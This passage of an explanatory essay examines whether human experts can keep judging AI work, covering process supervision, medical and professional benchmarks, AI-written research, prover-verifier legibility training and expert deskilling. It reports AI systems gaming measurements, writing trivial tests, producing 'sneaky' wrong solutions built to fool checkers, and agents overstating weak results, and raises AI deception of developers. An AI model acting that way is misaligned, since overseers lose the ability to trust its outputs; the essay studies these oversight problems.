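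In one proposed training method, a model writes each step of its reasoning as a claim with a probability. Because real results come slowly, a second model predicts them and provides an immediate reward. Each real result corrects the second model when it arrives, and training relies less on the predictions if they have drifted too far from the results. The scoring rule rewards honest probabilities. For example, the penalty could be the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For a claim that is true 60% of the time, stating 60% then gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 80% gives 0.28.

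In a training experiment, a model learned from a fixed verifier until its real performance had fallen by 90%. When the researchers updated the verifier with real results for 10% of the answers, performance stayed six times as high as with the fixed verifier. But those results came from running programs, which takes a fraction of a second, so the experiments don't show that the method would work when results take years. For the heart drug, the second model's predictions would guide training for ten years before the first correction. The alarm meant to detect drift also failed its first test.

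A model can game measurements of the world, though not the world itself. This limits Reddy and Karmakar's further claim that reality is the one source of reward that a model cannot game. A model rewarded for making new materials according to the A-Lab's software could learn to produce samples that the software misidentifies. One rewarded for suppressing irregular heartbeats could have recommended flecainide, which suppressed them but increased deaths among heart attack survivors.

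### Supervising the reasoning

Other researchers would rather reward good reasoning than good results, an approach called *process supervision*, as opposed to outcome supervision. In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued that people can use it for questions whose outcomes come too late to train on, such as long-range forecasts and policy. They also argued that people can inspect each step of a system trained on its process, whereas a system trained on outcomes has an incentive to find any method that improves its measured results, including deceiving the people who measure them.

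In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school mathematics problems. Rewarding only the final answer produced about as many correct answers as rewarding each step. But getting the reasoning right required feedback on the steps, or feedback from a model that imitated it. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a mistake in the reasoning fell from 14.0% in the best earlier system to 3.4%. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared two verifiers on harder competition problems. For each problem, both verifiers chose from 1,860 attempts. The one trained on individual steps chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, and the one trained on final answers 72.4%.

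People labelled about 800,000 steps for the OpenAI experiment, which they could do because the mathematics was at school level. The main weakness of process supervision is that it needs people who can judge the steps. If AI systems reason in ways that no specialist can follow, nobody can label the steps. A supervisor may also reject a good step because it looks strange.

In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method in which a supervisor scores each action by how promising it looks, and the AI system is trained to maximize only the score for its next action. In one experiment, a model had to write software tests and then code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that almost any code would pass. With the new method, the later reward for passing did not affect how the model wrote the tests, so it had no incentive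 to make them trivial. But such a system cannot learn plans whose value its supervisor can't foresee. The commentators on AlphaGo's second game, for example, would have given move 37 a low score.

Developers can combine the two approaches by using results to train the supervisors. A chemist who learns which of the steps she approved led to a working material will score later steps better. How fast she improves depends on how quickly results come back and whether somebody reads the X-ray data correctly.

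## Fields where neither proof nor experiment decides

A lawyer who advises a client to settle a case will never learn what the court would have awarded. A manager who closes a factory cannot find out how the company would have done with it open. Clinical trials show how well a treatment works on average, but they rarely show whether a doctor gave one patient the best advice. In such work the main standard is what other experts think. In English law, since the Bolam case of 1957, a doctor has generally not been negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what he did, and judges can set that opinion aside only if it is illogical.

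Lean can check a mathematical proof even if nobody can follow it any more. Medicine, law, management and much research on AI safety have no such fallback, so a decline in the number of people able to judge the work would do the most damage there.

### Doctors who edit AI answers

The most direct evidence of a ceiling comes from HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Doctors wrote about 48,000 criteria for good answers, covering qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication, and GPT-4.1 decided which criteria each answer met. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

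OpenAI also asked doctors to answer the same questions, either unaided or by editing an AI model's answer. Unaided doctors scored lowest. Doctors could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them. But unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3, from April 2025, outscored doctors, and OpenAI reported that doctors' edits to the newer models' answers no longer raised the scores.

By this measure, doctors' edits went from improving AI answers to not improving them in about seven months. But the measure has gaps. A doctor who deleted a misleading sentence gained no points if no criterion covered it, and one who shortened an answer so that a patient would read it might have lost points for completeness. GPT-4.1 also graded its own answers. Editing tests whether doctors can produce a better answer, and a doctor who can't may still recognise a dangerous one.

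In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional. About a third of its examples came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the test, notes that at least three doctors adjudicated every example. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors scored 43.7, although they had unlimited time and access to the web. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which can search the medical literature. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports a score of 60.5 for the company's newest model. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. The doctors had no AI help, so the scores don't show whether a doctor could have improved the AI's answers.

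The doctors' low score is also mildly encouraging. Doctors answering alone fell well short of a standard that groups of doctors had set. This suggests a group can recognise a better answer than its members would write, at least when it can work out the criteria in advance.

Doctors also tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in their everyday work before its launch and rated 99.6% of 6,924 responses safe and accurate, objecting to about 28. The 99.6% doesn't account for any errors they missed, and reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are this rare.

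### Blind comparisons of professional work

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI tested models on a wider range of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and financial analysis. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

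In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. By April 2026, GPT‑5.5 had reached 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%.

Two experts who compared the same pair of answers agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right verdict and the experts made independent mistakes, each expert would be right about 82% of the time. But comparisons of marketing plans or legal memos may have no single right verdict, and some of the disagreement may come from taste. When other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's version.

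In about 3% of their ratings, experts called the model's work catastrophic, meaning that it would do real harm, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. A win rate counts such a failure the same as a slightly worse slide deck. A hospital or law firm would care more about how often the AI's work is dangerous than about how often experts prefer it.

Patwardhan and colleagues also measured how long judging takes. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do a task, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but the advantage fell to 1.12 times after allowing for an expert to review its work and redo whatever fell short. On these averages, an expert who reviews everything can finish tasks at most 3.7 times as fast as before, even if the AI is instant and always right. Companies therefore have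 a strong incentive to skip the review.

AI developers have the same incentive when they test models. OpenAI's July table for GPT-5.6 gives no win rate against professionals. It lists ratings on GDPval-AA, a version of the test by the firm Artificial Analysis that compares models with one another. The ratings put GPT-5.6 Sol 254 Elo points above GPT-5.5, so it should win about 81% of their comparisons. *WorkFactory* (2026) ran GDPval-AA itself, using an AI model to choose the better of two submissions. The model's instructions were to look for evidence in the files, and never to guess which system had produced a submission or favour one because of its position. Its choices are still opinions, unlike the undisputed game results that determine chess engines' ratings.

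### Where experts still did better

Experts did best in a test of management advice described in *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026). Forty-seven professionals wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work, such as a staffing decision that requires a German company to consult its works council. Each question had a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover. Two experts marked each answer without knowing who had written it. An answer counted as solving the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general quality.

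The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%. Experts also wrote answers to 33 of the questions. Their solve rate was 92.4%, and markers ranked their answers ahead of all six models' answers 74% of the time.

The design favoured the experts in two ways. Question writers had to revise each question or checklist until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. The experts who answered the 33 questions had also written the checklists, which other people then used to mark the answers. The experts' answers met 94.9% of the checklist points, against 61.9% for Fable 5 across all the questions. Average scores for general quality were much closer, at 4.33 for the experts and 4.14 for Fable 5. Much of the experts' lead therefore came from points they had chosen in advance.

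GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in most GDPval comparisons but solved only half of the EuroExec questions. One likely reason is that GDPval tasks spell out what the client wants, whereas EuroExec questions state a goal and leave the writer to decide what matters. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval task descriptions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. If this explains the gap, experts will keep their advantage longest in work that includes deciding what question to answer.

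EuroExec's markers often disagreed as well. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.34, which means that two experts put a given pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time, close to the 71% agreement on GDPval. These differences average out over many questions, and Arnal and colleagues found that 100 questions were enough to rank the six models reliably. Even the ten harshest markers and the ten most lenient produced nearly the same ranking. Weak individual judges are therefore good enough to rank models, but they are much less useful to a client deciding whether to follow one piece of advice, because the client has no other questions to average over.

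Arnal and colleagues also had an AI model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, mark the answers. Its rankings matched individual experts' rankings more closely than the experts' rankings matched each other, though it gave the best models higher marks than people did and the worst models lower ones. Arnal and colleagues conclude that people remain the better judges. The closer match may only reflect that the AI model applies one consistent standard, while standards vary between experts. Agreement with experts is not evidence that an AI judge would notice a mistake that most experts make.

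### Better, flawed or well presented

When experts prefer an AI answer, or cannot improve it, the answer may be better. It may also have faults they can't see, or its presentation may have swayed them.

Presentation had some effect on GDPval results. Claude Opus 4.1, which won most often in 2025, stood out for layout and formatting, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to check its files for errors, especially formatting errors, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of this effect is fair, because a client can't use an unreadable slide. But AI systems may find it easier to improve the style of their work than its content. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which nine models revised their own literary translations and improved fluency more than faithfulness.

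The experts may also have guessed which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. An expert who recognised these habits could have favoured the AI's work or marked it down.

Researchers could separate the three explanations with three tests. In one, editors rewrite a doctor's answer in the AI's style and the AI's answer in the doctor's, without changing the advice. Suppose experts preferred the AI's advice to the doctor's 80% of the time before the swap. If they still prefer it 75% of the time afterward, presentation explains little of the preference. If the figure falls to 25%, presentation explains most of it.

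Another test is to plant serious faults, such as a wrong dose, in some of the AI's answers and see whether experts catch them, as researchers did with papers they sent to *BMJ* reviewers. Researchers can also take old cases whose outcomes are now known, such as patients whose diagnosis a biopsy later confirmed, and check whether the advice experts prefer was more often right.

| Explanation | Swapping the presentation | Planting faults in the AI's answers | Cases with known outcomes |
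|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer is better | Experts still prefer the AI's advice | Experts notice most of them | The AI's advice is right more often |
| Experts can't see its faults | Experts still prefer the AI's advice | Experts miss many of them | The AI's advice is right no more often, or less often |
| Presentation sways experts | Their preference follows the presentation | Experts miss more of them in polished answers | The AI's advice is right no more often, or less often |

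People can plant only the faults they understand, so planted faults can't include a mistake that no doctor would recognise. Cases with known outcomes avoid this problem, but they exist only for questions whose answers are now known, and experts who judge those well may judge others badly. OpenAI and Arnal and colleagues did not run these tests on HealthBench, GDPval or EuroExec, so the AI's wins on HealthBench and GDPval fit all three explanations to some degree.

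### AI research papers and the authors who asked the question

Experts also judge research papers mostly by opinion, and their opinions vary. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a second committee at the NeurIPS conference would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI developer could exploit this by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the acceptances.

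To find better judges, Kirgis and colleagues turned to people who had already spent months on the question. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They gave the two papers overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and were confident in their verdicts.

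The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half their credit.

In this case, AI was better at judging the work than at doing it. The agents had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections the authors raised later. One agent reviewed its own paper over dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance, but it responded to its reviews by adding caveats when the paper needed a new experiment.

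The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a tiny sample, though GPT-5.6 Sol failed in a similar way when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The larger limitation is that the judges were assessing work well below their own level, on questions they had already answered. The experiment shows that experts can recognise poor research, but a limit on their ability to judge would show up only with research better than their own.

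An AI judge might help earlier by rejecting bad proposals before anyone pays for the experiments. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,099 proposals taken from papers submitted to the ICLR conference. The AI judge had to decide, without seeing the results, whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis. Ho and colleagues labelled each proposal sound or unsound according to the reviewers' scores for the original paper, and left out papers on which the reviewers disagreed.

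On average, twelve AI models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. If half of a set of proposals are sound, only 55% of those the models approve will be. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that was not clearly strong, approvals fell to 20% of the unsound proposals and 36% of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected everything. About 65% of the proposals approved from the same set would then be sound.

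These error rates measure disagreement with human reviewers, who had seen the finished papers and their results. So Ho and colleagues asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. The models' verdicts also changed greatly between the two sets of instructions, and a judge that depends so heavily on wording is a poor substitute for an expert.

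### Research with and without a score

AI agents do much better at research when a program can score the result. In 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic had a team of agents work on the AI safety problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The weaker model stands in for people who supervise AI systems that outperform them. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents improved on the results of human researchers in a limited comparison.

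Researchers usually score such experiments by how much of a performance gap the training closes. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 90% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model instead reaches 75% after training on the weak model's answers, it has closed half the gap. An agent can try hundreds of methods and keep whichever scores best.

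But the researchers can calculate this score only because they know the correct answers, which nobody would know in the situation the experiment imitates. The score therefore can't show whether a method that works in the experiment would also work when people supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, so somebody has to judge that.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew this distinction in a 2025 essay on whether people can safely automate alignment research. In empirical alignment research, experiments give researchers feedback, as they did for Wen and colleagues' agents. Conceptual alignment research deals with questions such as how an AI system might come to deceive its developers, or what evidence would justify trusting it with more power. It usually produces arguments, which people have to judge mostly by thinking about them, much as they judge philosophy.

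Conceptual research is harder to hand to AI because developers have little to train on except people's ratings of arguments, and raters may reward an argument that is merely plausible. Experts also disagree about existing human arguments. No experiment has settled the dispute between Christiano and Wentworth, for example. A subtly wrong argument about how to supervise AI would be a good way for an AI system to mislead its developers.

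Carlsmith thinks that people can judge conceptual work to some extent and that automated empirical research could help, for example by producing better ways to detect deception or to train AI systems that reason honestly. Developers would then have more reason to trust an AI system's arguments, even those they could not fully assess.

This plan depends on how much of the work is empirical. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were doing empirical research with code, data and measurements, and they still failed at deciding what evidence would answer the question. A program can often do the scoring once somebody has made that decision, but until then the authors' judgement is the only check on whether the agents are measuring the right thing.

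## Whether the pool can be refilled

Where human judgement is the only check on AI work, much depends on how fast people can learn. The argument that the pool of judges shrinks to nothing assumes people learn slowly. Researchers can test this assumption in Go and chess, because programs have been stronger than every human player for years and can grade human moves.

### Learning from a stronger player

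Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. Professionals' moves hardly improved in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, which supports the assumption that human skill rises slowly. After 2016, when players could study with programs stronger than themselves, the average move improved by about 0.6 percentage points. The move that first set a game apart from all earlier games improved by about 1.1 points.

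The players did more than copy the AI. About 40% of their moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a position nobody had played before. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, suggests that people's decisions improve when they can see an AI's reasoning.

The gain is small compared with the machines' lead. Shin and colleagues studied only the first 60 moves of each game, 30 per player, where most of the learning seems to happen. At 0.6 percentage points a move, a professional from after 2016 would finish the opening with about a 68% chance of beating one from before, equivalent to a lead of about 130 Elo points. Around the start of 2017, a later version of AlphaGo won 60 quick online games in a row against leading professionals, which suggests a lead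 of at least 500 Elo points. By this rough estimate, people recovered at most about a quarter of the machines' lead, and the programs have improved since.

In Go, people learned whatever they happened to notice. In chess, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach players specific ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They looked for patterns in its internal calculations that separated the plans it chose from the plans it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. These two filters removed about 98% of the candidates, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn.

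Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles based on these patterns. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52. After studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's intended continuations, they found its move in 24 of 51 new puzzles of the same kinds. All four improved, one from no correct answers to five out of 12 and another only from six out of 16 to seven out of 15.

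In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmasters had missed ideas like this but appreciated them once they saw the moves, and one called an idea "very nice" but "hard to spot". Their comments fit the view that checking work is easier than producing it.

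The players closed about 30% of the gap on these puzzles, where the right answers were AlphaZero's own moves. Nobody measured whether they played better afterwards, and a few dozen puzzles could hardly make much difference to AlphaZero's lead of some 800 rating points. The study also had no control group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. They did include a control when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a pattern than from random positions.

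In both games, people can trust the teacher because it wins. But a student who learns from an AI system's proof or diagnosis may be learning a mistake, and she may not be able to spot it without the skill she is trying to acquire.

### Answers that a weaker reader can follow

More people can judge an answer if its producer makes it easier to follow, even if nobody becomes more skilled. AI researchers call this quality *legibility*. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of it at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. When the researchers rewarded a large model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and, eventually, largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had on solutions the model wrote before this training, according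 to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

Kirchner and colleagues then added a checker, a model trained with about a thousandth of the large model's computing power. In each round, the checker learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The large model earned rewards in an "honest" role for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the checker accepted. The next checker then trained on those wrong solutions. After several rounds, people could judge the large model's honest solutions as accurately as its solutions from before the training.

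The model's accuracy improved only half as much as it did when the reward depended on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% under the correctness-only reward.

The training also made the sneaky solutions harder to catch. In one problem, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After one round, the sneaky solution gave 5 × 9 as 36, an obvious error. After three rounds, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, giving 75, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the error.

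The method failed when the checker had about a ten-thousandth of the large model's computing power, and also when the two were equal. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a checker can be too weak to verify anything, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, there is a limit to how much weaker than the model a checker can be, even when the model writes legibly.

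The people in this experiment could presumably have solved the problems themselves with more than 45 seconds. So the result is good evidence that clear writing saves judges' time, the main shortage when OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, but weak evidence that it lets people judge work above their own level. The method also needs problems with known answers.

Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that a weak checker can follow, without changing the answer. The training penalises the second model for making a wrong answer convincing. Together the models solved 56.9% of a set of school problems, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained by a method like the 2024 one. But Kim and Lee used small, old models, and they did not test whether people found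 the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

AI systems don't automatically become easier to follow as they improve. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. It gave weaker models longer and longer portions of each piece and measured how much their answers improved. The leading openly published models did relatively poorly on this measure. People can also rewrite AI work to make it clearer, as the nine mathematicians did for the unit distance disproof, but that takes experts' time.

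### When the help is switched off

The best-known evidence that AI can reduce people's skill comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In a Danish trial of 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 59.1% of patients with the software and 46.6% without it. Only the more experienced doctors improved significantly.

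*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested what happens to doctors' unaided skill. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% after.

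The true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The patients may also have differed, for example if doctors began reserving the software for those they were most worried about. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later paper that draws on Norway's national registry, reports that evidence is scarce on whether doctors learn or lose skill. It adds that studies of routine practice have cast doubt on how much the software helps.

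If the Polish result is real, it matters for judges because the software took over the task of spotting problems, as an AI critic would for a referee. The referee might catch more errors with the critic than alone, but become worse at catching the ones it misses.

Go and chess players may have avoided this because they still had to find their own moves. Professionals play their games without help, and the grandmasters tried each puzzle before they saw AlphaZero's answer. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment has compared the two ways of using AI in the same profession. But referees could easily write down their own objections before reading the critic's.

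### The people who would become judges

Today's doctoral students will be the judges of the 2030s and 2040s. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, of the Indian Institute of Science, told The Indian Express that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes" and that young researchers had had little time to adapt. Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, said the October release had wiped out the programmes of many early-career mathematicians, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. He said some of them feared they had contributed to the results by using AI tools, which might make them less willing to discuss their work. Both professors were giving their impressions within weeks of the release, and neither gave a count of people who had changed subject or left.

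In the bell-curve model, losing recruits shrinks the pool of judges much less than a rise in the quality of AI output does. Suppose a field of 10,000 specialists with 30-year careers loses half its recruits for ten years. It would then have about 8,300 people, and the number able to judge output three standard deviations above the average would fall from 14 to 11. If the quality of output also rose by one standard deviation in that period, the number would fall to 0.3. Losing recruits would matter more if the most talented students left first, or if those who stayed never became as skilled as their teachers.

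Terence Tao's argument is about how mathematicians become skilled. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, he said that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that optimising for it alone is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but are not their destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, and people may never make them if a machine solves the problem first. Tao also wrote that the AI results were leading to far fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations than traditional breakthroughs do.

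*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) explains why that would reduce the number of judges. Collas regards theorems as the residue of mathematics and understanding as its product. A theorem can be copied, but each reader has to rebuild the understanding through seminars, refereeing and teaching. Reading a correct proof, repairing it and making it something others can build on takes years, and AI companies leave that work to researchers without paying for it. Collas argues that using the mathematical literature doesn't deplete it, but that the number of people who digest new results can shrink.

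Tao and Collas both have a stake in how society values mathematicians. Students have always learned from solved problems, and Go professionals improved after machines overtook them. But Go players still had tournaments to practise for, whereas young mathematicians get jobs mainly by proving something new. Departments could instead reward clear explanations of AI proofs, and writing them would give students practice in judging.

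### How to measure the race

The pool of people who can judge AI work won't shrink if better explanations and training raise the level of work people can judge as fast as AI work improves. Most of the studies above can't show whether this is happening, because they measured how well people play or detect adenomas. Kirchner and colleagues did measure judging, but only on school mathematics.

A yearly test could measure it directly. Organisers would give 200 specialists, chosen at random, ten recent AI proofs each, half of them wrong, and a fixed time to judge them. They would count as judges those who got at least nine right, a score that only about two of the 200 would reach by guessing. The next year, a new random sample would judge both the old proofs and a new set from the latest models. For example, the results might be:

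| Specialists | Proofs | Number who get at least nine right |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 sample | 2027 | 60 |
| 2028 sample | 2027 | 70 |
| 2028 sample | 2028 | 45 |

Here people have improved, and 70 of them can now judge the old proofs, up from 60. But the newer proofs are harder and only 45 people can judge them, so the pool has shrunk by a quarter. It would not have shrunk if at least 60 people could judge the newer proofs.

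The organisers would have to keep the old proofs secret and know which ones were wrong. AI companies could supply rejected drafts with confirmed errors, though these are probably easier to spot than errors nobody has found. A Lean version would be enough to show that a written proof was correct only if it followed the same argument, which the Navier–Stokes code did not always do.

The same test could measure the effects of clearer explanation and lost skill separately. Half the specialists could read the proofs as the AI wrote them, and the other half could read versions rewritten for clarity. The difference in their scores would show how much clearer writing helps. The organisers could also let some specialists use AI critics and ask others who normally use them to work alone. If the scores of those working alone fell each year while the others' held steady, that would show that specialists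 were losing skill and the critics were making up for it.
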